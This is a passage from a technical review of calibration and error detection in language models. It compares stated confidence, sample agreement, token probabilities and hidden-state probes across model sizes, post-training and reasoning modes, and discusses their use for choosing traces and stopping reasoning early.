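AUROC is better evidence. For stated confidence, it rises from near chance to about 0.7 at 4 billion parameters and then levels off. For agreement between samples, it is still rising at 32 billion. For confidence judged from a response's wording, it falls as models get larger. Tao and colleagues attribute this to small models often failing to follow instructions, because the model that rates the wording gives such responses low scores and many of them are wrong.

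Part of the rise in AUROC comes from fewer lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows the answers to a fraction K of the questions and guesses the rest, with a chance c of guessing right. Its accuracy is a = K + (1 − K)c. Nothing in its output can separate a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so even an ideal signal can't have an AUROC above

K/a + (1 − K)c / 2a

This limit comes from *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*. With ten options per question, it would be about 0.83 for the smallest Qwen3 model and 0.98 for the largest. Agreement rose by 0.19 over the same range, so fewer guesses could account for much, but probably not all, of that rise.

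The improvement is compatible with the finding by Tan and colleagues that repeated errors make up a larger share of mistakes in larger models. A larger model also repeats its right answers more reliably, which raises the AUROC of agreement even if the remaining errors are harder to detect.

The effect of size on calibration in base models depends on the signal. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) cite Kadavath and colleagues (2022) among the studies that found larger base models better calibrated on multiple-choice questions, where confidence was the probability of the answer token. Their own experiments used open questions and measured confidence as the share of 50 samples that gave the most common answer. On that measure, base models that answered directly were well calibrated at every size, including those with under a billion parameters.

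### Before and after post-training

Early work found that base models' probabilities were well calibrated and that post-training made their calibration worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* cites Kadavath and colleagues, Tian and colleagues, and OpenAI's GPT-4 report for this. Much of the concern was about reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards replies that people prefer. Tian and colleagues found that the confidence such models stated was better calibrated than their answer probabilities, so asking a model for its confidence looked like a remedy.

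Newer comparisons of matched base and post-trained models also find that post-training worsens the calibration of token probabilities. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* tested six pairs from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on MMLU. Post-training raised accuracy in all six, but it also raised the ECE of the answer probabilities, by 0.158 on average. Most of the increase (0.131) remained when the researchers gave the chat models the base models' plain prompt, so the chat format isn't the main cause.

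Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, tested three matched pairs, one of them Llama-3.1-8B again, each on three multiple-choice sets. The ECE of the answer probabilities got worse in all nine comparisons. The ECE of stated confidence improved in six of them. Their results for Llama-3.1-8B help explain why:

| Question set | Version | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | ECE, stated | ECE, answer probability |
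|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | Base | 0.822 | 0.492 | 0.330 | 0.080 |
| | Post-trained | 0.822 | 0.904 | 0.085 | 0.085 |
| MMLU | Base | 0.641 | 0.482 | 0.166 | 0.005 |
| | Post-trained | 0.684 | 0.918 | 0.237 | 0.059 |
| CommonsenseQA | Base | 0.708 | 0.468 | 0.240 | 0.077 |
| | Post-trained | 0.759 | 0.911 | 0.159 | 0.115 |

Average stated confidence was a little under 50% on all three sets for the base model and a little over 90% for the post-trained model. The higher figure happens to be closer to the model's accuracy on ARC-Easy, where it gets most questions right, but further from its accuracy on MMLU. Average confidence varied little with the difficulty of the set in either version, so the post-trained model's lower ECE on ARC-Easy is poor evidence that post-training taught it to judge its answers. Stated confidence did not have a lower ECE than the answer probabilities in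 any of the 18 model and dataset combinations, unlike in the older chat models that Tian and colleagues tested.

This also helps explain why *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports worse stated confidence after post-training in all six pairs. The models were asked about every answer option in turn, and three out of four options are wrong, so a general shift towards high numbers is bound to hurt the results. Similarly, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, found an average ECE for stated confidence of 0.191 in base models and 0.287 in post-trained ones, across 30 models and eight classification tasks. Some of that gap may come from the prompts, which included two worked examples for base models but only format instructions for post-trained ones.

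Tao and colleagues found the opposite for Qwen3, with post-training improving both ECE and AUROC for all three signals. In the study of six pairs, however, the ECE of Qwen3-4B's answer probabilities rose from 0.043 to 0.242 after post-training. Differences in measurement could explain the disagreement. Tao and colleagues used a single prompt with detailed formatting rules, which base models follow poorly, and averaged token probabilities over the whole response, including the explanation. The other study gave base models text to complete and measured only the probability of the answer letter. This second method is a fairer test of a base model's calibration, since the Tao result may partly reflect how well a model follows instructions.

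Agreement among samples also tends to become overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues explain this through the training objective. Pretraining minimises the average of −log p for the text that actually comes next. Suppose that on one kind of question a model gives its favourite answer a probability of 0.7 and a single alternative 0.3, but the favourite is right only 60% of the time. Its average loss is

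−0.6 log 0.7 − 0.4 log 0.3 = 0.696

Lowering the probability from 0.7 to 0.6 would reduce the loss to 0.673. Training should produce this easy improvement, as long as the model can predict from the question how its answers will be distributed.

Rewarding correct answers creates no such pressure. If the model gives the more likely answer with probability p, its expected reward in this example is 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p. This is highest at p = 1, when the model always gives that answer. Its samples then agree completely and are right 60% of the time.

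The experiments mostly fit this account. Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 evaluations on trivia and maths, and found that post-trained models were often overconfident where base models weren't. They also compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The version trained to imitate example replies, with the same loss as pretraining, stayed fairly well calibrated, but the version then trained on pairs of preferred and rejected replies (direct preference optimisation) did not. The comparison covers only one line of models, but it separates the training stages, which most comparisons can't do.

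Calibration can worsen without ranking getting worse, and most of these studies measured only calibration. In Kumaran's abstention experiments, the answer probabilities of four post-trained models, with reasoning turned off, still predicted correctness with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for the two forms of stated confidence.

There is even less evidence about probes. Ghosh and colleagues planned to compare the signals on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, which would have come closest to a matched test of all three signals. They had to abandon the comparison because the base model used essentially two of the five confidence labels, CERTAIN and NO_IDEA. Their probes for disagreement worked on both versions. At the best layer, the base model's probe had the higher AUROC on four of the five question sets where both were usable (for example, 0.936 compared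 with 0.863 on obscure facts). Each score is based on about 100 questions, so differences of this size could be noise, and the probes predicted disagreement rather than correctness.

Probes for information other than correctness suggest that post-training can change how closely a model's outputs match its hidden states. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested probes for information supplied in the prompt on four public checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B. Probe accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953 after the first stage of post-training and then stayed level, while the model's failures to recall the information fell from 194 to 58 out of 400. The probe's and the model's rankings also became more alike. A correctness probe might behave differently, since the facts it concerns aren't in the prompt. Miao and Ungar found that steering directions for confidence carry over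 from base to tuned models, but that doesn't establish how well either version's hidden states predict errors.

### Turning reasoning on and off

Reasoning seems to improve stated confidence. When Tao and colleagues turned on Qwen3's thinking mode, calibration improved clearly and AUROC somewhat. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) attributes the gain in calibration to exploring alternatives and backtracking. Removing these parts of the chain of thought reduced the benefit, and prompting non-reasoning models with examples of such reasoning produced similar gains. This suggests that a model can revise its confidence as it works, even without special training.

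How well agreement between samples predicts errors depends on whether the wrong answers vary, and reasoning appears to make them vary less. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Asaad Althoubi ran Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off. Each model answered 1,171 problems eight times in each mode. The problems came from MATH-500, two sets of competition maths (AIME and AMC), and two multiple-choice sets, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science).

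The main measure is the collision index, the chance that two wrong answers drawn at random from the samples for one problem are the same:

C = Σ n(a) × (n(a) − 1) / (n × (n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong samples, n(a) is the number that give wrong answer a, and the sum runs over the distinct wrong answers. Suppose three of the eight samples are right and five are wrong. If the wrong ones split four to one, C = (4 × 3 + 1 × 0) / (5 × 4) = 0.6, and the vote selects the repeated wrong answer by four to three. If they split two, two and one, C is 0.2 and the vote selects the right answer with three votes.

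The table shows the average index and the share of problems where fewer than half the samples were right. Voting is likely to pick a wrong answer on those problems.

| Benchmark | Model | Collision, thinking off | Collision, thinking on | Mostly wrong, off | Mostly wrong, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 8B | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.114 | 0.034 |
| | 32B | 0.297 | 0.487 | 0.118 | 0.030 |
| AIME | 8B | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.798 | 0.170 |
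| | 32B | 0.096 | 0.193 | 0.787 | 0.139 |
| AMC | 8B | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.305 | 0.060 |
| | 32B | 0.163 | 0.594 | 0.314 | 0.048 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 8B | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.470 | 0.339 |
| | 32B | 0.609 | 0.744 | 0.388 | 0.273 |
| MMLU-Pro | 8B | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.214 | 0.150 |
| | 32B | 0.590 | 0.771 | 0.186 | 0.114 |

The collision index rises with thinking in all ten comparisons, with a median increase of 0.133. If thinking made no difference, the chance of all ten rising would be 1 in 1,024. That overstates the evidence a little, since both model sizes answered the same problems, and four of the ten individual 95% intervals include zero.

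A more serious worry is that thinking removes many errors, so the two averages cover different problems. On MATH-500, the 8B model made at least two errors on 117 problems with thinking off but on only 25 with it on. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems where both versions made at least two errors. One of the ten comparisons had too few such problems. The index rose in the other nine, by a median of 0.124, so the change in problems doesn't explain the result. (The study also reports that thinking cut the number of distinct answers on MATH-500 from 522 to 339 for the 8B model. That is weaker evidence, because a model with fewer errors would give fewer distinct answers anyway.)

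With thinking on, the share of problems with mostly wrong answers fell from 0.369 to 0.136 on average, though the drop was much smaller on the multiple-choice sets than in competition maths. Thinking therefore makes wrong votes rarer, even though it makes the remaining errors more alike. When one to three of the eight samples were right, the 8B model's vote was still correct 6.7% of the time with thinking on and 13.0% with it off, compared with 14.9% and 20.1% for the 32B model. There were too few of these problems to establish the difference firmly.

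On MATH-500, voting removed a little under a third of the 8B model's errors in both reasoning modes. It raised accuracy from 0.948 to 0.964 with thinking on and from 0.844 to 0.894 with thinking off, a gain about three times as large.

Agreement also became a slightly worse predictor of correctness with thinking on. On MATH-500, its AUROC fell from 0.952 to 0.918 for the 8B model and from 0.956 to 0.939 for the 32B model. On the other four benchmarks combined, it fell by about 0.06 for both models, but this figure may exaggerate the harm. With thinking off, the 8B model's accuracy ranged from 19% on AIME to 76% on MMLU-Pro, so part of agreement's high AUROC could have come from differences in difficulty between benchmarks. The range was much narrower with thinking on. When the five benchmarks were scored separately, only three showed a higher AUROC with thinking off.

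### Log-probability and weighted votes

The effect of reasoning mode on token log-probability is harder to interpret. Althoubi fitted a linear model that combined six signals to predict correctness on MATH-500. For Qwen3-8B, the weight on the answer's log-probability was +0.129 with thinking off and −0.176 with thinking on. The negative weight means that a more probable answer counted as a sign of error. One possible reason is that the final tokens only copy an answer already reached in the chain of thought, whether right or wrong.

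The study describes this as log-probability predicting correctness in one mode and error in the other, a stronger claim than the weights support. Each weight applies with the other five signals, including agreement, held fixed, so log-probability alone could still be higher for right answers. The reversal didn't occur in the 32B model, where the log-probability weight was negative in both modes (−0.080 and −0.379), and the weights have no confidence intervals.

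Althoubi tested whether signals that separate right from wrong answers can be used to weight votes and improve on plain majority voting. The study compared seven weighting methods on eight models (the four Qwen3 versions, two Olmo reasoning models and two Gemma models) and five benchmarks, for 280 tests in all. After correction for the number of tests, none showed a significant improvement over plain majority voting. Without correction, five tests had p-values below 0.05, fewer than the roughly 14 expected by chance.

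The weighted vote matched the plain vote in 98.5% of cases. In the remaining 1,010 or so, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. If exactly one of the two votes was right in each of those, weighting raised accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points. A test on a few hundred problems couldn't detect a gain that small, so weighting may still help slightly, but these signals are unlikely to bring a large benefit with eight samples. The tests didn't cover methods that discard low-scoring samples before the vote.

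For Qwen3-8B with thinking on, counting hedging words such as "maybe" and "wait" gave an AUROC of 0.807 on MATH-500. After Althoubi adjusted for output length, it fell to 0.474, no better than chance. Harder problems produce longer responses with more of these words, so the count mostly measured length.

### Which changes help which signals

| Change | Signal | Likely effect | Strength of the evidence |
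|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | Stated confidence | Lower ECE, mainly through higher accuracy; ranking improves up to a point | Moderate: one model family on one exam |
| Larger model | Agreement | Better ranking in post-trained models | Moderate: same family and exam, with fewer lucky guesses as part of the cause |
| Post-training | Answer probability | Worse calibration | Strong: all 15 comparisons in two studies of matched pairs, though Tao and colleagues disagree |
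| Post-training | Stated confidence | Higher numbers, which help on easy questions and hurt on hard ones | Strong for the rise, mixed for ECE |
| Post-training | Agreement | More overconfidence | Moderate: many models, but only one lineage split by training stage |
| Thinking on | Stated confidence | Better calibration | Moderate: same weights, mostly Qwen3 |
| Thinking on | Agreement | Wrong answers more alike, but fewer bad votes | Fairly strong for Qwen3, which supplies both fixed-weight pairs |
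| Thinking on | Log-probability | Less useful alongside other signals, and possibly misleading | Weak: two fitted models, with a reversal in only one |

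## Probes and majority voting on reasoning traces

People can use a score for a reasoning trace to decide whether to trust its answer, to pick one trace out of several, or to stop the model early. Deciding whether to trust an answer mostly requires separating correct from incorrect answers across different questions. Picking a trace requires separating them among answers to the same question, and stopping early requires separating them among successive answers within one trace. A probe can do well at one of these tasks and badly at another.

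### Judging one trace

A reasoning model often reaches an answer, checks it and tries another approach, so a single trace can contain several answers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to predict whether each answer was correct. They split traces into chunks at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to find and grade the answer in each chunk. The probe's input was the last-layer hidden state at the end of the chunk. The probe could be a small neural network, but a linear one was often good enough.

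The researchers tested six reasoning models on three maths sets and one logic set. When they trained and tested probes on the same dataset, the ECE was 0.10 or lower in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, and 0.13 or 0.14 in the other three. Two of those three were on AIME, where the test set had at most 30 problems. The next table shows the results of moving the probes for R1-Distill-Llama-8B between datasets. Each cell gives the AUROC, with the ECE in brackets.

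| Trained on | GSM8K (maths) | MATH | AIME (maths) | KnowLogic (logic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 (0.05) | 0.80 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.25) | 0.56 (0.10) |
| MATH | 0.83 (0.04) | 0.84 (0.03) | 0.76 (0.28) | 0.63 (0.08) |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 (0.17) | 0.74 (0.19) | 0.81 (0.31) | 0.67 (0.07) |

The maths probes ranked logic answers poorly, but even the probe trained on logic reached only 0.67, so weak transfer is just part of the problem. Every transferred probe was poorly calibrated on AIME. About 77% of the model's intermediate answers on MATH were right, compared with 35% on AIME, so a probe trained on MATH greatly overestimates how often AIME answers are right. Xi and colleagues' trivia probe instead gave scores that were too low on MATH-500.

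Zhang and colleagues also trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which doesn't write long reasoning traces. On MATH, this probe did much worse than the reasoning model's probe in both ranking and calibration, even when they scored only the reasoning model's final answers. They suggest that training on long traces strengthens the encoding of correctness. But the reasoning model's probe also had more training data. Each instruct response counted as one chunk, so 1,000 problems gave at most 1,000 examples, compared with 6,259 from the reasoning model. The hidden state at the end of a long trace can also reflect checks that the model has already written out.

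Probes could predict correctness to some extent before the answer appeared. Their accuracy was 65% a tenth of the way through a chunk and peaked at 79% near the end. That peak is only slightly above the roughly 77% that always predicting "correct" would have achieved if right and wrong chunks were equally long. AUROC, which isn't inflated by a high share of correct answers, also rose towards the end of the chunk.

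### Which failures a probe misses

Even a reliable warning that a trace is wrong doesn't show whether the model could still have recovered. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* studied this with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on hard maths problems. Its probe beat a text baseline by 0.03 to 0.04 AUROC, less than the 0.05 the researchers had set in advance as the minimum for concluding that the probe was using information in the hidden states.

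They then sorted the wrong traces by restarting the model from different steps. Let V(t) be the share of continuations from step t that reach the right answer. The best value still to come in the trace is

V*(t) = max V(u), over all steps u ≥ t

A wrong trace is a capability gap if V* is 0.1 or lower before any reasoning, a PIT if V* first falls that low at a later step, and a near miss if V* always stays above 0.1. Suppose the researchers run eight continuations from each of steps 0 to 4, and 5, 4, 6, 0 and 0 succeed. V* is 0.75 at steps 0 to 2 and 0 afterwards, so the trace is a PIT that went wrong at step 3. The dip at step 1 doesn't count because the success rate rose again at step 2.

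With a cut-off of 0.5, the probe for the 8B model missed 81% of PITs and 47% of near misses. Its miss rate for capability gaps was within two percentage points of that for PITs, so it was worst at detecting traces the model could no longer recover from. This resembles the finding that probes detect repeated errors less well than varied ones, although continuations of a PIT don't have to give the same wrong answer. After controls for difficulty, length and other factors, the difference between PITs and near misses was 12.5 percentage points for the 8B model. For the 4B model it was 3.7 points, below the researchers' preset minimum of 8.

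A probe trained differently reversed this pattern. The researchers trained it on the success rates of continuations from wrong traces, using hidden states from the same layers. For the 8B model, the original probe gave a random PIT a higher score than a random near miss 76% of the time, and the new one did so 40% of the time. The hidden states do contain information about how a trace failed, but training on final correctness doesn't teach a probe to use it well. (The probes also differed in other parts of their design.)

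Finding the step where a PIT went wrong was harder still. These steps tend to come late, at a median of 70% of the way through the 4B model's traces, so the baseline was a rule that always guesses a fixed fraction of the trace's length. A probe trained to find the step never beat this rule in ten runs on 2,289 PITs. Averaging five such probes did beat it under one of two training schemes, so the probes may detect slightly more than length. Noisy labels could be hiding some of this signal, since each label came from only 4 to 16 continuations per step, mostly at every second step.

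### An early signal, and attempts to use it

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) compares agreement among samples with a probe trained on correctness, across different questions. The earlier table of results did not include this comparison. On 200 maths problems with Qwen2.5-3B, a linear probe at the end of the trace had an AUROC of 0.953, compared with 0.823 for agreement among five samples and 0.674 for stated confidence.

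The probe's lead is probably exaggerated. On another sample of 89 traces, the same model's full-trace AUROC was only 0.800. Oddly, Qwen2.5-72B also got only 33% of the problems right, fewer than the 3B model (53%) and the 14B model (65%). A likely reason is that many of its responses were cut off or written in a form the grader couldn't read. A probe at the last token would easily detect a cut-off response, and the 72B model did have the highest cross-validated AUROC of the nine models tested (0.977). Villuri and colleagues found the same kind of shortcut when models wrote unfinished conclusions.

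A probe on the hidden state from the first reasoning step avoids most of this problem. It predicted the final outcome with an AUROC of 0.787, while a classifier that used word counts from the same step scored 0.590. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model conceals its awareness of errors. But the hidden state can also contain information about the question, so the probe may partly be detecting hard problems, and word counts represent a text poorly.

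To control for difficulty, they sampled five traces for each of 50 problems and compared right and wrong traces on the problems that had both. Wrong traces had higher error scores. The standardised difference d was 0.55 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.63 for the 7B model, 0.13 for the 14B model and 0.69 for Llama-3.1-8B. If the scores are roughly normal with equal spread, d corresponds to an AUROC of

Φ(d / √2)

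where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That gives about 0.65, 0.67, 0.54 and 0.69, far below 0.953. For a distilled DeepSeek reasoning model, the difference ran the wrong way (d = −0.30), though only 14 problems had both kinds of trace.

Yuan and colleagues then tried to improve the model's answers with the signal. They steered hidden states by removing the part that lies along the probe's direction ŵ:

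h′ = h − α(h · ŵ)ŵ

At α = 1 this removes the component, and at α = 8 it leaves a component seven times as large in the opposite direction. Accuracy changed by between −6 and +4 percentage points. Asking the model to try again lowered accuracy by 3 points, and retrying only the answers known to be wrong raised it by just 1 point. Mixing hidden states from a correct trace into an incorrect one in equal parts cut the 3B model's accuracy from 65% to 0% because the output became incoherent.

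These results don't establish their conclusion that the signal is diagnostic and not causal. Incoherent output shows that the patch damaged the model, so it can't show whether the model uses information about correctness. Retrying an answer doesn't test causation. Subtracting the error direction did seem to help, raising the 7B model's accuracy on problems with mixed outcomes from 33% to 47%. Those percentages fit a test set of 15 problems, so the gain was probably two answers, too few to show whether the signal is causal.

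*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* had a similar result. It tested seven ways of choosing a steering direction, including using a probe's weights, and none consistently made the model more successful. The evaluations were small, but the two studies give good reason to expect that simply adding or subtracting a direction that predicts errors won't correct them.

### Choosing among traces

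A score can separate easy questions from hard ones and still be useless for choosing among answers to the same question, as in the two-question example from Zhou and colleagues. This is true even of a perfectly calibrated probe. Suppose a model answers two questions five times each.

| | Easy question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Probe score for every answer | 0.80 | 0.20 |
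| Majority voting | Right | Wrong, if a wrong answer repeats |
| Chance that the probe's pick is right | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The probe's overall AUROC is 0.80, but its pick is random. On average, the probe and majority voting each get one of the two questions right, while a perfect selector would get both.

Tiny changes to the scores could make the probe choose correctly every time or never. If the wrong answer to the easy question scored 0.79 and the right answer to the hard question scored 0.21, the probe would choose correctly both times, with a Brier score of 0.157. If those scores were 0.81 and 0.19, it would choose wrongly both times, but the Brier score would rise only to 0.163. Training a probe to predict correctness across many questions therefore does little to teach it to get these small differences right.

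Xi and colleagues found roughly this pattern in practice. They sampled 32 traces per question, picked the one with the highest probe score, and compared its accuracy with majority voting and with a perfect selector, which succeeds if any of the 32 traces is right. These are the results for Qwen3-14B:

| Question set | Overall AUROC | Within-question AUROC | Accuracy, highest probe score | Accuracy, majority voting | Accuracy, perfect selector |
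|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.948 | 0.743 | 0.778 | 0.771 | 0.879 |
| EntityQuestions | 0.913 | 0.700 | 0.315 | 0.306 | 0.447 |
| Natural Questions | 0.826 | 0.587 | 0.458 | 0.492 | 0.695 |
| SimpleQA | 0.704 | 0.561 | 0.074 | 0.077 | 0.246 |

(The AUROCs come from ten samples per question.)

For Ministral-3-8B, voting was slightly more accurate on three sets and the probe on one. Changing the probe's layer didn't help much. On TriviaQA, the accuracy of the probe's picks stayed between 0.748 and 0.778 across all 40 of Qwen's layers.

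The methods nearly tied partly because the choice among samples often doesn't matter. Only 266 of the 1,000 TriviaQA questions had both right and wrong answers among ten samples. The perfect selector is also a generous upper bound, because a model has many chances to guess correctly in 32 attempts. Voting may also have lost some accuracy because it again grouped answers by wording.

Voting beat the probe more clearly in Yuan and colleagues' maths experiment. With 12 traces per problem from Qwen2.5-3B, voting reached an accuracy of 0.75, compared with 0.62 for the probe, 0.56 for a random trace and 0.88 for a perfect selector. But in Orgad and colleagues' maths experiment, the probe beat voting by 0.13. Their probe had up to 10,000 training examples and used the exact answer tokens, while Yuan and colleagues trained theirs on 100 problems and used the last token of the trace. The studies also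 used different models, so it isn't clear which of these differences matters most.

### Separating answers to one question

The looped-model study gives better evidence that hidden states can separate right from wrong traces for the same question. Its main model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. The test used synthetic logic questions, and the probe used only the first 48 tokens of each response. The researcher excluded responses that already contained an answer by then.

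In 73 pairs of one right and one wrong response to the same question, the probe scored the right response higher 74% of the time (95% interval 64% to 83%). Question difficulty can't explain this. The result doesn't necessarily conflict with that of Xi and colleagues. Their within-question AUROC for Qwen was also 0.74 on TriviaQA, and their value of 0.65 over all four datasets falls inside the interval.

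However, the words of the response were just as informative. A simple classifier based on the same 48 tokens scored 75% on these pairs, and a fine-tuned language model scored 72%. Much of the signal seems to reflect how soon a response will commit to an answer. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong response committed first in 185, and the probe was right on 76% of those. On the other 52, it was right 52% of the time, about the same as guessing.

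The effect was much weaker elsewhere. The probe ranked 53% of pairs correctly on grade-school maths problems, and 57% of pairs correctly on logic problems with another version of the model. The intervals for both figures include 50%, the rate expected by chance.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* also tested whether a probe could choose among four finished responses. On the 39 questions where the four included both right and wrong answers, the probe chose a right one 34 times, compared with 23 expected from random choice. A selector that used only surface features, such as length and whether the response had a final-answer line, chose correctly 35 times. Most of these sets contained a response with no readable answer, and avoiding it was often enough to choose correctly. When the researcher kept sampling until all four responses had readable answers, the probe chose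 correctly on 27 of 32 questions and the surface selector on 24. With so few questions, a difference of three could easily be chance.

Choosing among responses before they are finished could save computation. In another test, the model started six responses to each of 180 harder questions, and a probe kept two after 80 tokens. The final choice was right 45.6% of the time, compared with 40.6% when the same probe chose among three finished responses. The interval for the difference included zero, and the early method generated slightly more tokens per question (868 versus 814).

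### Stopping a trace early

Zhang and colleagues used their probe to stop a trace at the first intermediate answer whose score passed a threshold. They tested this by replaying complete traces from R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH, where full traces were right 88.6% of the time. A threshold of 0.85 saved 24% of the tokens and lowered accuracy to 88.2%, or about two fewer correct answers out of 500. A threshold of 0.9 saved 19% with no loss of accuracy.

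They also compared the probe with stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers. At a similar token cost, the fixed rule was about 82.5% accurate and the probe 87.4%, so the probe helps decide which traces to cut short. But the experiment covers only one model and one dataset, and the researchers report the thresholds on the same problems they used to compare them. The replay also used traces that they had already divided into chunks with answers, which a live system would have to do while the model is writing.

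A seemingly simpler method is to interrupt the model every so often, make it give its current answer, and stop once several answers in a row agree. This resembles sampling consistency, except that the answers aren't independent. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model picks the right one 60% of the time. If three independent samples agree, the probability that they are right is 0.6³ / (0.6³ + 0.4³) = 0.77. If the second and third answers merely repeat the first, the probability stays at 0.6.

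Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, tested 3,520 versions of the agreement rule on maths problems, across 18 combinations of model, question set and random seed. They varied how many recent answers to check, how many of them had to agree, how often to interrupt and how early the model could stop. They generated each trace once and forced answers from copies of its unfinished text, so the interruptions couldn't change the reasoning. They set three pairs of requirements in advance. Average accuracy could fall by at most 1, 2 or 3.5 percentage points, with average token savings of at least 10%, 20% or 30% respectively. The rule also had to save tokens in most of the 18 combinations.

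No rule met any of these requirements. Only 40 rules kept the loss to 1 point, and the best of them saved 0.2% of the tokens. The shortfall is this large partly because the researchers gave every combination equal weight. When they pooled all the problems, the best safe rule narrowly missed the 10% target.

The main problem is that a forced answer is often a placeholder. In one trace, the model gave 37 ten times in a row before reaching the right answer, 46. When the researchers used two different prompts to force answers from the same unfinished text, the answers differed 54% of the time in the first tenth of the trace and 16% of the time in the final third. If the model had settled on an answer early, the wording of the prompt should have mattered much less.

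Requiring longer agreement made premature stops less common but lost most of the token savings. With 12 matching answers in a row, the rule saved 32% of the tokens, and 10.6% of its stops were on an answer that the model later abandoned. In 155 of these 216 stops, the rule kept a wrong answer that the model later corrected. In 16, it kept a right answer that the model later changed to a wrong one, and in 45 both answers were wrong. With 24 matching answers, the savings fell to 13%, and 7% of stops were still on answers the model later abandoned.

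Mo and colleagues applied the same three requirements to DEER, which met them all. DEER asks for a trial answer at a natural break in the reasoning and ends the reasoning if the model's confidence in that answer is high enough. Its figures are below, with those of the agreement rules and the hidden-state probe.

| Stopping rule | Tested on | Change in accuracy, points | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
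| Probe score above 0.85 | One model, one maths set | −0.4 | 24% |
| Probe score above 0.9 | Same | 0 | 19% |
| Agreement, best rule losing at most 1 point | 18 combinations | −0.9 | 0.2% |
| Agreement, most accurate rule saving at least 10% | Same | −2.7 | 10.9% |
| DEER, strictest requirement | Same | −0.3 | 28.2% |

DEER also met the requirements on held-out problems and on two models that the researchers hadn't used to develop the test. This shows that early stopping can be safe without access to hidden states. Mo and colleagues didn't test a probe, so their results don't show whether DEER is better than one. The token savings depend on how long a model's traces are without early stopping.

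The timing of the check also matters. Moving the agreement rule from fixed intervals to DEER's natural breaks raised its best saving from 0.2% to 3.9%, for a loss of at most 1 point. DEER's confidence measure saved 13.9% at fixed intervals and 28.3% at the breaks. Zhang and colleagues' probe scores answers at the ends of chunks, which are close to such breaks, so some of its savings may come from the timing of its checks. A fair comparison between the probe and DEER would have to test both at the same points in the same traces.

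## Experiments that combine the signals

Sampling consistency misses errors that a model repeats in every sample, and a probe sometimes scores a rare wrong answer above the correct majority answer. Because the signals fail on partly different questions, a score that combines several of them might predict errors better than any one alone. The improvement depends mostly on how much the signals' mistakes overlap.

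### When a second signal helps

Suppose two scores are each normally distributed among right answers and among wrong answers, with the same spread in both groups. A score's separation d is the standardised difference between its two averages, so its AUROC is again Φ(d/√2). Let r be the correlation between the two scores within each group. The best weighted sum of the scores then has a separation D, where

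D² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2r·d₁·d₂) / (1 − r²)

If d₁ = 1.5 and d₂ = 1.0, the two signals have AUROCs of 0.856 and 0.760 on their own. With r = 0, D² is 3.25 and the combined AUROC rises to 0.899. With r = 0.6, D² is 2.27 and the combined AUROC stays at 0.856, because wrong answers that look correct on the first score usually look correct on the second too. In the table, the first signal's AUROC is fixed at 0.856 and the second signal's varies.

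| AUROC of second signal | r | AUROC, best weights | AUROC, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.690 | 0 | 0.879 | 0.864 |
| 0.760 | 0 | 0.899 | 0.894 |
| 0.760 | 0.6 | 0.856 | 0.838 |
| 0.821 | 0.8 | 0.857 | 0.852 |

A weak signal with unrelated errors (first row) adds far more than a strong signal with overlapping errors (last row). The best weight on the second score is proportional to d₂ − r·d₁, so it is zero when r equals d₂/d₁. An equal-weight average uses the same weights whatever the value of r, and in the last two rows it does worse than the first signal alone.

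Studies usually report the correlation over all answers together. This overstates the overlap between two useful scores, because both tend to be higher for right answers. With r = 0 and equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the two scores in the worked example would still have an overall correlation of 0.27. *Confidently Wrong* found rank correlations of only 0.28 to 0.48 between a probe and agreement among eight samples, so those two signals seem worth combining.

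### Adding hidden states to everything in the output

In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) measured what hidden states add to a detector that already uses most of the information in a model's output. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on two cybersecurity tasks. In the open recall task, the model read a description of an attack technique or software weakness and wrote its catalogue identifier. A response counted as wrong only if it contained an identifier missing from the catalogue, so a real identifier for the wrong entry counted as right. The other task was a multiple-choice exam with about 1,750 questions.

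The researchers divided the output information into five blocks:

- the answer itself (the identifier or the chosen letter);
- surface features, such as length and format;
- the text of the answer;
- token scores and agreement among samples, plus stated confidence in the recall task;
- the prompt.

They combined the blocks by stacking. A separate logistic regression scored each block, and another weighted the five scores. They then added a sixth score, from a probe at 70% of the model's depth, and measured the change in AUROC.

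| Task | Model | Output only | Probe only | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open recall | Qwen | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
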